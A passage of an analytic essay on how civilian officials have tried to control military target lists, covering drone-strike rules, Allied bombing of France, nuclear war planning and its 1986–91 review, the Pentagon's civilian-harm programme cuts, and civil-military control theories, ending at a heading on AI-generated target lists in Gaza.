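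President Donald Trump replaced the guidance in 2017. His rules dropped the requirement of an imminent threat and let commanders approve strikes within a plan for each country, without White House review of each one. The rules still generally required near certainty that strikes would not harm civilians, but they allowed exceptions. The New York Times reported in 2021 that in some countries the standard for adult men was only "reasonable certainty". President Joe Biden's memorandum of October 2022 restored the near-certainty standard and closer White House control. In February 2025 CBS News reported that Pete Hegseth, Trump's new defence secretary, had loosened the limits again, giving commanders more freedom to order air strikes and raids and letting them target a wider range of people.

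The casualty data are too poor to show what four rule changes in twelve years achieved. In 2016 the Director of National Intelligence announced that 473 strikes outside war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 civilians. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom that tracked the strikes, estimated between 380 and 801. The official figure was a single total for seven years, so it cannot show whether deaths fell after May 2013. The government reported that 53 strikes in 2016 had killed one civilian. In 2019 Trump cancelled the requirement to publish these figures, and no official series combines CIA and military strikes across the later rule changes.

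Even accurate counts of civilian deaths would not show whether the standard itself works. When a president tightens the rules, forces may carry out fewer strikes, which would kill fewer people even if each strike were as dangerous as before. Loosening the rules may have the opposite effect. Judging the standard would require comparing deaths per strike in similar places, using a source that counted the same way throughout.

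### When ministers wanted more bombing

Civilian officials can loosen limits on bombing as well as impose them, as the British War Cabinet did in January 1943. Under its policy for occupied France, then only eleven weeks old, crews were not to attack if they doubted their accuracy and a large error could seriously damage a populated area. But German submarines based on the French Atlantic coast were helping to sink Allied ships at nearly twice the previous year's rate, and Admiral Dudley Pound, the head of the navy, wanted to flatten the ports.

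Eden had objected in December to the unnecessary slaughter of French civilians, and the air staff doubted the raids would work. Pound still persuaded the War Cabinet, including Eden, to approve them. The Air Ministry then told Harris that he could aim wherever he liked in the ports, even if the bombs destroyed every residential district. Dodd and Knapp call this the only explicit order of the war for area bombing in France.

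The raids wrecked the town of Lorient but left its concrete submarine shelters intact. By March, Pound could claim only that the bombing had prevented three submarine cruises, when Germany had more than 240 submarines in operation. Harris complained that the policy was futile, and the committee in charge ended the major British raids.

The ministers had some reason to be frightened, because the submarines could have lost Britain the war. A limit that a cabinet sets for itself lasts only as long as the cabinet thinks the limit is safe to keep. The airmen's doubts protected the French better than the written policy did.

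### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

The strikes on Iraq's leaders failed because staff were wrong about who was in the buildings, and a casualty limit does little to prevent such mistakes. The Pentagon later built a programme that partly addressed this problem. In January 2022, five months after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, the defence secretary ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm. The plan, published that August, listed 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025.

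Several of the actions concerned target lists. Commands were to study the civilians living around possible targets. "Red teams" would challenge the identification of a target before a strike, and staff would learn how expectations can distort what people see. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would advise commands, and a database would record reports of harm in a standard format. Congress passed a law requiring the Pentagon to run the centre and have a policy on civilian casualties.

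In May 2026, the Pentagon's internal watchdog (DoD Inspector General, 2026) found that the department had mostly completed more than half of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025, but that the programme was already struggling. Hiring was slow, and the senior committee in charge did not decide which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024. It tracked progress with a tool that relied on offices' own reports, and one official called the data incomplete and inaccurate.

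In February 2025 the acting head of Pentagon policy and the secretary of the army each proposed abolishing the centre or cutting it heavily. The army's proposal would also have ended the plan and the policy. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law that required the centre, and its June budget reduced the programme's funding and posts. The army stopped funding the red-team instructors and the database, which was due to start work that October. The senior committee stopped meeting.

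Yet by April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a decision on either proposal. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) says he ended the program. The two accounts are largely compatible. One regional or functional command had shed most of its civilian-harm staff by March 2025, a month after the proposals, and an official at another did not want to spend money on something that might soon change. A civilian official can remove a restraint without signing an order if subordinates expect its funding to be cut.

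Hegseth asked the most senior commanders about cutting the programme soon after he took office, and Defense One reports that they advised against it. Officials from the Joint Staff and the regional commands told the inspector general that the cuts would increase the risk to American forces and their missions as well as to civilians. They said that hitting the wrong target wastes munitions and takes staff away from their normal work. The positions were reversed in the dispute over North Vietnam, when officers complained that civilian officials were too careful.

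In its reply, the department defended the cuts mainly on legal and managerial grounds. The under secretary for policy said that the centre still had full-time staff and therefore met the law, and that both the centre and the policy should reflect the present leadership's priorities. He promised to review both but rejected a plan to ensure compliance. The inspector general answered that the law requires the centre to perform particular tasks, not merely to exist. According to the inspector general's summary of the reply, the department did not claim that the programme had slowed operations or led to American deaths, which would have been a stronger reason for cutting it.

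Some critics think the review was too gentle. The centre's former chief of harm assessments called the review a "whitewash" in The Intercept (2026). In a later Intercept report (2026), Wes Bryant, who held that post and was among more than 30 people the department pushed out, said that the centre survived as legal cover and had little or no influence on operations. He has an obvious grievance, but he also knew the work. Just Security notes concerns about the inspector general's independence, since Trump's government dismissed the previous one and the successor had ties to the government. But an inspector general who wanted to please Hegseth would be unlikely to have invented the missing staff and the cancelled database, so the main findings seem reliable.

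Other checks weakened in the same period. The Intercept (2026) lists the dismissal of the military's top lawyers among Hegseth's measures. Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other Democrats told him in July 2026 that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to meet its legal duties.

Defense One reports that American forces have killed hundreds of civilians since the cuts, including, by most accounts, the children at a school in Minab, Iran. A working civilian-harm team might have questioned the school's place on the target list. The total alone is not good evidence about the programme, because the United States also began larger air campaigns, in Yemen in 2025 and Iran in 2026, which would probably have killed many civilians even with the programme at full strength.

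The cuts have made it harder to tell whether such limits restrain a target list. On the day the inspector general's review came out, the commander of the war in Iran dismissed reports of civilian deaths and said that his forces could not corroborate reported strikes on hospitals and schools. The database that the army stopped funding could have helped them. According to Defense One, the backlash may yet lead the Pentagon to restore part of the programme.

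## Why did civilian officials lose track of the nuclear target list?

After Truman's order of August 1945, American presidents kept the power to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they had far less say over the choice of targets. From 1960 a military staff in Omaha, Nebraska, chose the targets and assigned weapons to them in a secret document called the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. Presidents and defence secretaries sent written guidance on what the plan should contain, but for about 25 years hardly any civilian official could check whether the planners had followed it.

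### One plan, written in Omaha

In the 1950s each regional commander had a separate list of nuclear targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SIOP-62 Brief* (1961) describes a March 1960 analysis which found that Strategic Air Command (SAC), the air force's nuclear force, planned to strike about half the targets and other commanders the rest. Often more than one commander wanted the same target. The navy was also about to get missile submarines, and some in the air force wanted SAC to control them. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent recalls proposing a compromise to his air force superiors in which the navy would keep control of the submarines, but a joint staff next door to SAC would write a single plan. President Eisenhower then put SAC's commander in charge of that staff.

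GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (1991) describes how the targeting work was divided. The president signed a broad directive. The defence secretary turned it into a paper of fewer than 20 pages on planning assumptions, attack options and types of target. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs expanded that into about 250 pages, including the level of damage required. The targeting staff in Omaha then spent about 18 months picking installations from an intelligence database, grouping them into aimpoints and assigning weapons.

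In theory, civilian officials in the Pentagon could check the plan, because the planners briefed them on the targets before finishing it and gave them a summary at the end. But the planners decided what went into the summary. They also had a special secrecy category for the SIOP, and the National Security Archive thought it possible that no civilian official had ever seen the plan itself. Senior officers had little more access. General Lee Butler writes in *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace* that he had never had access to the whole plan before he took over SAC in January 1991, even when he was responsible in Washington for the policy behind it.

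### How a percentage fills a list

The SIOP's planners worked to a minimum chance of destroying each target, rather than a limit on casualties. They calculated the chance of destruction by multiplying the chance that a weapon would arrive by the chance that it would then do the required damage. For example, a weapon with an 80 per cent chance of arriving and an 87.5 per cent chance of then destroying the target has a 70 per cent chance overall.

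If one weapon's 70 per cent chance of success is not enough, planners add more weapons. Two weapons both fail 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so the chance that at least one succeeds is 91 per cent. With three, it is 97.3 per cent. Planners therefore need two weapons to reach 90 per cent and three to reach 97 per cent.

Extracts from Fred Kaplan's book *The Bomb* on the blog Energy Skeptic give the requirements in the first SIOP. The last two columns below use the invented figure of 70 per cent for every weapon.

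| Required certainty | Targets | Weapons for each | Total weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 95% | 213 | 3 | 639 |
| 90% | 592 | 2 | 1,184 |
| 80% | 715 | 2 | 1,430 |

That comes to 3,274 weapons for 1,527 targets, or 2.1 each. Kaplan reports an average of 2.2 in the real plan, so the invented figure is probably close. Raising the 90 per cent group to 97 per cent would add 592 weapons but no targets. An official who approved the change might only see a percentage rise by seven points, and the same could happen with a confidence setting in targeting software.

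Historians disagree about the exact damage requirements. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) cites evidence from the historian David Rosenberg that planners wanted up to a 97 per cent chance of destroying each of the first 200 aimpoints, rather than only the first seven. If each weapon has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target, reaching either 95 or 97 per cent takes three weapons.

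The estimates used in the calculation mattered as much as the requirement. If analysts decide that a bunker is stronger than they thought, the chance that one weapon will destroy it might fall from 70 to 60 per cent. Two weapons would then give only an 84 per cent chance, so meeting a 90 per cent requirement would take three instead of two. GAO found that estimates of the strength of some Soviet targets had changed several times, but only once because the Soviets had strengthened them.

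Planners also underestimated each weapon's destructive power because they counted only blast damage, not fire or radiation. Under the first plan, a Russian city the size of Nagasaki would have received three 80-kiloton weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves"* (2004). Together, those weapons had twelve times the explosive power of the 20-kiloton bomb that wrecked Nagasaki.

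*A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) explains that the Omaha staff assigned every weapon the services gave them. Nobody, military or civilian, was responsible for deciding how many the plan needed. A shortage of weapons would normally have forced somebody to ask whether being a few percentage points more certain of destroying a target was worth the extra weapons.

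### Kistiakowsky and McNamara

George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, made the first civilian inspection of the target list in November 1960, when he attended three days of briefings by the Omaha staff. His colleague George Rathjens recalled in an interview for the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986) that, as he understood it, the navy had instigated the visit because it feared that the air force would use the plan to strengthen its own position.

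Kistiakowsky found that the planners were following their directives. In his *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower*, he traced those directives to a study that Eisenhower had approved, but added that the study had closely followed SAC's own earlier war plans, so SAC was largely following its own guidance. He also doubted that the plan was as objective as the briefers claimed, because the planners had worked out two very important parts on computers and then redone them by judgement.

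He recommended putting the plan into effect, since it was the best anyone could expect in the circumstances. He also recommended reviewing the directive and the damage criteria before the next plan. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, wanted new criteria too. He wrote in *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers* that targets should be "really destroyed once instead of several times". Eisenhower disliked the plan's destructiveness but approved it, and it came into force in April 1961. That June the Joint Chiefs calculated that a full attack would kill about half the Soviet Union's 217 million people and another 104 million in China.

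Robert McNamara, the next defence secretary, was appalled too, and wanted the president to have choices short of attacking everything. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, objected that a Soviet strike could destroy any weapons held in reserve, and that limiting an attack made sense only if the Soviets limited theirs. Both objections were reasonable, and nobody has fully answered the second.

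McNamara got some of the changes he wanted. By the 1964 plan, a president could attack the Soviet Union without attacking China, or leave out Albania, Bulgaria and Romania, according to the National Security Archive's *US nuclear war plan option sought destruction China Soviet Union viable societies* (2018). But the 1963 plan, the first revised under him, required a 90 per cent probability of severe damage, so most of the duplication remained.

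McNamara may have restrained the list more through the budget. The air force wanted 2,300 long-range Minuteman missiles, and he held it to 1,000, which was still more than he thought necessary. Since the planners in Omaha assigned targets to whatever missiles they received, fewer missiles meant fewer strikes. But in the 1970s the services fitted missiles with several warheads each, and planners soon found targets for the extra warheads.

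### Nixon's and Carter's guidance

President Nixon signed new guidance in January 1974, and his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, followed it with detailed instructions. Both men wanted limited options, attacks small enough that a war might stop before it destroyed whole countries. Schlesinger also required up to 90 per cent certainty of damage, and more for some attacks. But the next nuclear war plan, or SIOP, which took effect in early 1976, contained no limited strikes.

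In 1974 the Joint Chiefs showed Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, what they considered a limited option for answering a Soviet invasion of Iran, which was to hit the southern Soviet Union with 200 nuclear weapons. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *‘The Bomb’ offers a chilling reminder of the dangerous futility*, Kissinger screamed, "Are you out of your minds? This is a limited option?"

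In a July 1980 directive, President Carter ordered planners to prepare smaller attacks, limit damage to urban areas, and include "withholds", which let a president order an attack that left certain targets alone. President Reagan asked for much the same in 1981. Burr writes that commanders followed Carter's guidance "loosely at best". Every strike option was still large, and the attacks that were supposed to spare cities would have destroyed them.

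Planners could probably take a city off the target list and still destroy it without breaking any written rule, because many military targets stood in or beside cities. They could, for example, bomb an airfield at the city's edge. In 1960 planners were already placing aimpoints to do the most damage to a whole cluster of military and urban targets, and Kaplan reports that SAC officers counted the civilian damage as a "bonus". Stimson had faced a similar problem in 1945, when he could check the names of the cities but not the aiming points.

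It is hard to say how much of this was defiance. Some generals plainly thought limited nuclear war was nonsense. But Schlesinger's instructions covered limited options only in general terms, which Burr suggests may be because nobody could think of realistic ones. The civilian officials also had nobody in Omaha to compare the guidance they issued with the briefing they heard.

### Franklin Miller's review

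By the early 1980s Franklin Miller, a civilian who directed strategic policy in the defence secretary's office, had begun to notice that the plan did not match the guidance. By 1986 he had assembled a group of analysts, and they had gained access to the targeting data that military planners in Omaha had kept from earlier officials. They found that the plan contained no limited options and no true withholds.

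With the support of the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, they drafted guidance for an option that really would spare cities and for a new set of limited attacks. They also dealt with overlaps in Europe, where the plans would have sent American pilots to attack targets that other commands were already going to hit.

The larger review took place under Dick Cheney, defence secretary from 1989. In a briefing on the plan, he noticed that it assigned 725 nuclear weapons to the Soviet transport network and asked why. According to reallyducksoup's *The illogic of nuclear escalation* (2022), a blog post, the general giving the briefing shrugged, promised an answer and never sent one. Cheney sent Miller to Omaha and told SAC's officers to let him see everything. The review ran from November 1989 to May 1991.

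*Reining in Nuclear War Planners* (Tannenwald, 2020) reports a case from Kaplan's book in which 69 warheads were aimed at a single Soviet anti-missile site. The damage requirement alone can hardly explain this. If a planner needed 69 warheads to be 90 per cent certain of success, each would have had only about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding on its own. Either somebody had made an extreme assumption about the site's defences, or different planners had added weapons without checking the total. Kaplan calls the SIOP an "aggregate of compartmentalized calculations", which fits either explanation.

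*U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc*, a 1991 Los Angeles Times article, reported that the review was removing well over 1,000 targets, and perhaps more than 2,000, from a list of about 8,500. The targets being removed included reserve airstrips and unmanned back-up command posts. The reviewers also changed rules that had assigned four or more weapons to targets such as underground command centres.

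Butler gives bigger numbers than the newspaper. He says he found 12,500 targets when he took over in 1991, set out to examine every one, and had cut them to 3,000 by the time he retired in 1994. He may have been counting something different from the newspaper, since one aimpoint could cover several installations. He had also become a campaigner against nuclear weapons by the time he told the story. The number of targets clearly fell, but any precise percentage would be unreliable.

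### Access, and the end of the Cold War

Nixon, Carter and Reagan had all asked for options smaller than an all-out attack, and a fourth directive would probably have failed as theirs did. Unlike its predecessors, Miller's group had the list of aimpoints and weapons, so it could compare the guidance with what the planners had done. It could then write instructions precise enough to be hard to misread, and check the next plan against them. By 1991 Pentagon officials were discussing changes with the Omaha staff in advance to find out how the planners would interpret them.

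Access to the data alone would not have been enough. Miller also had the backing of two defence secretaries, years to learn the subject, and allies in uniform. A former senior military officer told the Los Angeles Times that military leaders, not civilian officials, had asked for the review, and Butler had pushed for it as head of plans for the Joint Chiefs. Kaplan's history gives most of the credit to the civilian side. Both accounts are probably partly right, since GAO reports that the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs started the review together.

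The end of the Cold War accounted for much of the reduction in the target list. About 1,000 of the targets removed by 1991, somewhere between half and nearly all of them, were in Eastern Europe. Soviet forces were leaving the region, and Washington no longer regarded its governments as enemies. An arms treaty and smaller budgets were also due to reduce the number of American weapons, so planners would have had fewer to assign.

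But Miller's group had found the missing options by 1986, before the Cold War ended, so the political change can't explain that discovery. The change also wouldn't necessarily have shortened the list without the review. The number of targets had fallen only twice in the previous 45 years, and when better technology added weapons, planners quickly found new targets for them. Without someone checking, they could have moved the weapons meant for Bulgarian steel mills to more sites in the Soviet Union.

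The planners' expertise continued to give them power afterwards. Nautilus Institute's *Matrix of Deterrence* (2015) argues that between 1991 and 1996 Strategic Command, the headquarters that replaced SAC, used its detailed knowledge of targeting to hold back deeper cuts in the arsenal. Very few people in the White House or Congress knew enough about how planners turned guidance into targets to argue with them.

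### A plan for a war nobody fought

The SIOP is good evidence about whether planners followed civilian guidance, though most documents on the review remain secret and much of the story comes from Miller and Butler themselves. The 108 million Soviet deaths were a forecast, not evidence of what the strikes would have done, and nobody knows whether a limited attack would have stayed limited. The plan's political purpose was to deter a Soviet attack, and none came, but nobody can tell whether a list half as long would have worked as well.

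Errors in the nuclear plan also lasted longer because the plan was never used. During the bombing of North Vietnam and Yugoslavia, officials could read damage reports, see photographs and hear complaints from allies, and they changed the rules as they went. Planners in Omaha had no strike results to review, so an aimpoint with far too many warheads assigned to it could stay in the plan until someone checked.

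## Why did some interventions hold and others fail?

Three presidents asked the nuclear planners in Omaha for smaller attacks and mostly did not get them. Henry Stimson kept Kyoto off the atomic target list even though it was General Groves's first choice. Scholars disagree about what makes officers comply in one case and not in the other. Feaver's *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996) describes the underlying problem of needing armed forces strong enough to do anything civilian officials ask but obedient enough to do only what those officials authorise.

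### Huntington: leave the means to officers

The political scientist Samuel Huntington gave the classic answer in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Civilian officials should decide whom to fight, for what purpose and with how much money, and officers should decide how to fight. He called this objective civilian control and saw it as a bargain. In return for autonomy in military affairs, a professional officer corps "stands ready to carry out the wishes of any civilian group" with legitimate authority (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Democracy at Arms*). Civilian meddling breaks the bargain, he argued, because it undermines the professionalism that makes officers obedient.

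This implies that officials should set the aim of a campaign and leave the choice of targets to officers. It also implies that if officials choose targets themselves, the list will get worse and officers will become less candid. Something like this happened over North Vietnam, where the Joint Chiefs left targets off their lists because they expected officials to reject them.

American officers still learn Huntington's division of labour as the normal arrangement, according to an article by Peter Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn in the National Defense University's *Civil-Military Relations*, a set of readings for generals and admirals. Critics think his line between ends and means doesn't exist. Small Wars Journal's *It's Time to Ditch Huntington* (2025) objects that he tried to separate military operations from their political nature. Target lists are hard to fit into his division,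 since an air base in Montenegro could be both a sound military target and a diplomatic problem.

The Cold War also fits the theory poorly. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, a review of Feaver's work, reports his finding that the United States prevailed even though, by many of Huntington's own indicators, American officials never adopted objective control. Nuclear targeting came much closer to Huntington's prescription, because officials wrote broad guidance and left the rest to officers. The officers used that autonomy to write a plan that did not match the guidance.

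### Cohen: keep asking

Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) studies four wartime leaders: Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion. Cohen says in PBS NewsHour's *Conversation Supreme Command* that these leaders questioned their generals, often about small details, and expected frank answers, but did not dictate to them.

In January 1941, Churchill read a report on an exercise in which an invasion of Britain went very well for the Germans. He asked how many ships and aircraft the planners had given the Germans, what losses they had assumed and where the fuel came from. These assumptions mattered a great deal because the cabinet was about to decide whether to send tanks to North Africa or keep them at home.

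Cohen also points out that officers often disagree with one another. The Royal Air Force could not agree on whether to drop material that confused German radar. Its bomber commanders wanted to use it to protect their crews, while those defending Britain feared the Germans would copy it. Churchill had to decide because there was no purely military answer.

In Cohen's view, officials improve a target list more by asking questions about it than by choosing targets themselves. He therefore doesn't regard the lunches where President Johnson selected bombing targets as a model of strong civilian control. Johnson's government closely controlled the air war over North Vietnam but gave General Westmoreland a free hand in the South.

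The interviewer, Margaret Warner, raised the objection that Cohen could have hand-picked four brilliant men. He replied that an average politician can manage with relentless common sense. That answers the concern about brilliance but leaves the problem of selection, because all four leaders won their wars, and studying them cannot show how many persistent questioners lost theirs.

### Feaver: obedience depends on getting caught

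In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver compares civilian officials to employers who can't watch their employees all day. Officers' obedience depends on whether they expect officials to detect and punish evasion. Officials decide how closely to monitor officers and, according to the Ashbrook Center review, do so less intrusively when monitoring is more burdensome. Feaver calls evasion "shirking", a term that includes working hard at something the official did not want.

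In a simple version of the model, an officer evades an order when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of being punished. Suppose, with invented figures, that an officer gains 10 points by evading and loses 100 if punished. If officials detect half of all evasions and punish half of those, the expected penalty is 25 points and the officer complies. If secrecy rules cut detection to one case in twenty and the punishment rate stays the same, the expected penalty falls to 2.5 points and the officer evades.

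The model predicts that officers will follow an order when officials can easily check the result, such as whether a named city is still standing, and that they are more likely to deviate from an order when only planners can check it, such as one about an aiming point.

Officers rarely evade civilian control by openly defying it. In a later edition of the National Defense University readings, Kohn tells senior officers to avoid leaks, withholding information, "slow rolling" (deliberate delay) and going around their civilian superiors to Congress. One example of slow rolling is the general who reportedly promised Dick Cheney an explanation for 725 nuclear weapons and never sent one.

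Punishment is less certain than in the simple model. Bessner and Lorber's *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (2012) compares two clear cases of insubordination, General MacArthur's in Korea and General Colin Powell's obstruction of President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Truman dismissed MacArthur, but Powell kept his post. Neither Groves nor the planners in Omaha seem to have been punished, so exposure probably mattered more than punishment in the targeting cases.

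Feaver's model also doesn't cover whether an order is wise. He and Kohn hold that elected leaders have a "right to be wrong", and in 2022 eight former defence secretaries and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs signed a letter that used the same phrase.

### The cases side by side

These nine attempts at control differ in almost every respect.

| Case | Form of control | Number of decisions | Independent information | Time available | Support from the top |
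|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto, 1945 | Named target removed | One, repeated | Stimson knew the city | Eight weeks | Truman agreed |
| Truman's order, August 1945 | President approves each use | One per bomb | Little needed | About a week per bomb | Truman's own order |
| French railways, 1944 | Limits on deaths, in total and per place | One running total | German and French death counts | Weeks | Roosevelt backed Eisenhower |
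| Yalu bridges, 1950 | Attack postponed | One | An air commander's message | Hours | Truman gave way |
| North Vietnam, 1965–68 | Target approval and closed areas | Weekly for three years | CIA and civilian staff | Days to months | Johnson's own system |
| Iraq, 2003 | Referral at about 30 expected deaths | Perhaps 50 | Little; planners' estimates | Ample for planned targets | Rumsfeld's own rule |
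| Kosovo, 1999 | Vetoes by several governments | Hundreds | Little; mostly American data | Often two weeks | Leaders' own agreement |
| Nuclear guidance, 1974–81 | Written directives | Three | Planners' summaries | Years | Presidents signed |
| Nuclear review, 1986–91 | Inspection of the plan | Thousands of targets | Full targeting data | Years | Two defence secretaries |

The results below are judgements, and those on civilian harm rest on the weakest evidence.

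| Case | Obeyed? | Less civilian harm? | Political aim met? | Military cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | Yes | Probably | Mostly | Very small |
| Truman's order | Yes | Little or none | Yes | None visible |
| French railways | Partly | Probably some | Unclear | Small |
| Yalu bridges | Yes | Unknown | No | Riskier flights |
| North Vietnam | Mostly | Mixed | Partly | High |
| Iraq | Apparently | Probably, for planned targets | Unclear | None visible |
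| Kosovo | Yes | Probably some | Mostly | Probably a longer war |
| Nuclear guidance | Mostly not | Untested | No limited options | None known |
| Nuclear review | Largely | Untested | Largely | None known |

### Which conditions mattered?

Stimson and Truman each made few decisions, which helped because they could keep the whole matter in mind. Kosovo also suggests that fewer decisions are better, since more than 150 targets were still waiting for approval when the war ended. But planners evaded the three nuclear directives, so making few decisions is not always enough. The nuclear review covered thousands of targets and still worked, because Franklin Miller had analysts and years to do it. A minister in wartime rarely has that much staff or time, and a short list is probably a substitute for them.

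Officers also complied more reliably when everyone could see what would break the rule. An atomic bombing of Kyoto would have been obvious, and pilots could find the circle around Hanoi on a map. Carter's instruction to limit damage to urban areas was much easier to get around. But a clear number did not make violations easy to identify in the bombing of the French railways, because Tedder's limit of 100 deaths at each place applied to forecasts. Even a much deadlier raid did not prove that anyone had broken it. Clear lines also help the enemy, as North Vietnam showed by where it placed its missiles.

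Information from people who had not drawn up the target list made the greatest difference in the nuclear review. Stimson's own knowledge of Kyoto helped him in the same way on a smaller scale, but he failed over the aiming points, where he knew only what Groves chose to tell him. Reviewers missed the error that led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because they all used the same database.

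North Vietnam is the main case against the idea that independent information is enough to make civilian control work. The CIA correctly forecast that the oil raids would not stop the supplies, but Johnson approved them anyway.

Officials don't always need their own intelligence service, because rival officers will often supply the information. The navy apparently prompted the first civilian inspection of the nuclear plan because it feared the air force. Feaver and Kohn, in the National Defense University readings, say that Lincoln's difficulty was deciding which generals to listen to. They also explain why civilian officials distrust the phrase "best military advice", which sounds like a warning to accept the only option offered. Stimson faced something similar in July 1945, when his assistant cabled that all the military advisers favoured Kyoto as a target.

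An override also has to survive an appeal. Groves had no one left to appeal to once Truman agreed with Stimson, whereas MacArthur appealed to Truman over the Yalu bridges and largely won within hours. This explanation is partly circular, since a reversed order has by definition not held, but an official can still usefully ask beforehand whether someone more senior is likely to take the other side. A lack of appeals is not necessarily a good sign, since planners had little reason to contest the nuclear directives, which they could ignore.

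The evidence that stating a political aim helps is weaker. It did help in Kosovo, where Chirac, Blair and Clinton agreed what each could veto, and planners knew that targets in Montenegro would be difficult to get approved. During the bombing of North Vietnam, officials kept their reasons to themselves. Air Force Magazine (2015) describes the first target, Xom Bang, as important enough but not too important. Officers could not easily turn that into a rule for choosing the next target. But Stimson's order to spare Kyoto held even though he never settled on one reason for it. Nixon's government explained why it wanted limited nuclear options, but planners still did not supply them. Explaining the aim probably helps officers who are already willing to comply, but does little to restrain the rest.

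The evidence better supports follow-up as the explanation. Stimson kept refusing to allow Kyoto as a target and gave a separate order to the head of the air force, and Miller's group could check each new nuclear plan against the guidance. Miller's review and the earlier directives make the most useful comparison available, because the planners and the type of guidance stayed much the same while civilians' access to the plans changed. The end of the Cold War makes only the later results harder to interpret.

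Without follow-up, officials can miss how the enemy replaces what a strike destroyed. In North Vietnam, Parks explains, political limits kept aircraft away from the areas where supplies built up, so crews attacked bridges and other narrow points on the roads instead. A photograph shows a bridge whose main span had been bombed down and two dry fords that North Vietnamese engineers had bulldozed across the river. An official who read only the strike reports would have known that the bridge was destroyed, but not that the river could still be crossed.

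Persistent follow-up was not always enough to make an intervention hold. Churchill repeatedly wrote to Tedder about the raids on the French railways, but he had no practical way to stop them when the reported deaths passed the limit he had set.

Independent information and follow-up, backed by the power to act, are therefore the best-supported explanation for why some interventions held. This fits Feaver's model, and Cohen's questions are one way to raise the chance of detecting disobedience. Huntington's argument explains the damage to candour over North Vietnam better than it explains obedience. However, none of these conditions ensures that an order is a good one. Officers mostly obeyed Johnson's rules, for example, and the bombing still failed.

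### When Churchill asked about gas

In July 1944 the military chiefs were the ones who urged restraint. German flying bombs were hitting London, and Churchill worried that the Allied armies would be confined to a small part of Normandy. On 6 July he sent General Hastings Ismay, his military adviser, a minute about poison gas, which The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, later printed in full.

Churchill wrote that he would not use gas unless it was "life or death for us" or would shorten the war by a year. But he called it absurd to consider morality on the subject and asked for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using it would be worthwhile. He suggested drenching the cities of the Ruhr and many others so that most of their people would need constant medical attention.

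On 25 July Churchill demanded the report within three days. It listed about 60 German cities with more than 100,000 people, but the chiefs advised against gas because they did not expect it to be decisive. *Germ warfare plan in 1944*, a 1974 article in The Press on a history by Roger Parkinson, adds that the planners thought gas would bring an early advantage but then restrict the Allies' movements, and that German retaliation might damage morale in England. Churchill replied on 29 July that the report had not convinced him, but that he could not "make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time". He asked the chiefs to keep the matter under review.

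Langworth regards the popular story of Churchill's enthusiasm for gas as a myth. Churchill did ask for a study rather than an attack, and he set conditions. But in the minute he plainly considered using gas first, against cities full of civilians.

The planners' objections were practical. They thought a germ weapon code-named N, possibly anthrax, "could probably make a substantial change in the war situation", but they did not expect to be able to mount a sustained attack with it before mid-1945. In *Churchill and Gas*, Lewis (2013) argues that fear of retaliation, not a taboo, kept both sides from using gas, and the planners' reasons partly fit that argument. Soldiers had not always opposed gas either. In June 1940 the head of the army, Sir John Dill, proposed spraying it on German troops if they landed in Britain, though other officers objected strongly.

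Cohen could count the 1944 exchange as a success, since Churchill asked, the officers disagreed frankly, and he accepted their answer. Huntington could also count it as a success, because professional judgement prevailed. But stronger civilian control does not always mean fewer civilian deaths. If Churchill had insisted as firmly as Stimson did over Kyoto, and with the same backing, he might have put some 60 cities on a target list. British ministers had already pushed for bombing French ports in 1943 despite their air staff's doubts.

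### The cases nobody recorded

Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of six conditions. Even if each condition were simply present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, most of which never occurred. The cases are also not independent, because some of the same officials took part in more than one, and later governments drew lessons from earlier wars. Finally, anyone judging whether an official had enough information already knows the outcome, which can bias the judgment.

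Seven of the nine cases are American, and the other two involved American forces. A government that appoints its commanders differently, or has no large civilian defence staff, might get other results. *How to Kill a Military Career*, a comparative paper on civilian control, warns that military influence, tension, compliance and monitoring are hard to separate. For example, officers may obey an official but still quarrel over how closely they are monitored.

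Historians know about these cases largely because the people involved quarrelled. Stimson's dispute with Groves left diaries, cables and memoirs. A minister who talked a commander out of a target over the telephone may have left no record, so the surviving evidence probably understates how often easy interventions worked. A lack of recorded disputes can also mean that civilians were not scrutinising the military's choices. Westmoreland called Johnson the most thoughtful and considerate man he had ever met, and Cohen told PBS NewsHour that the compliment probably showed something was wrong between them.

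The records also omit targets that planners never nominated because they expected a refusal, such as Phuc Yen airfield in some weeks of the Vietnam war. Suppose planners want to attack 100 targets but submit only 70 because they think the minister will reject the other 30. If the minister then removes five, the documents show a refusal rate of 7 per cent, although 35 of the original 100 targets were dropped because the minister rejected them or was expected to. The minister might have approved some of the 30 that were never submitted.

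## How do AI systems produce target lists, and what did human approval add in Gaza?

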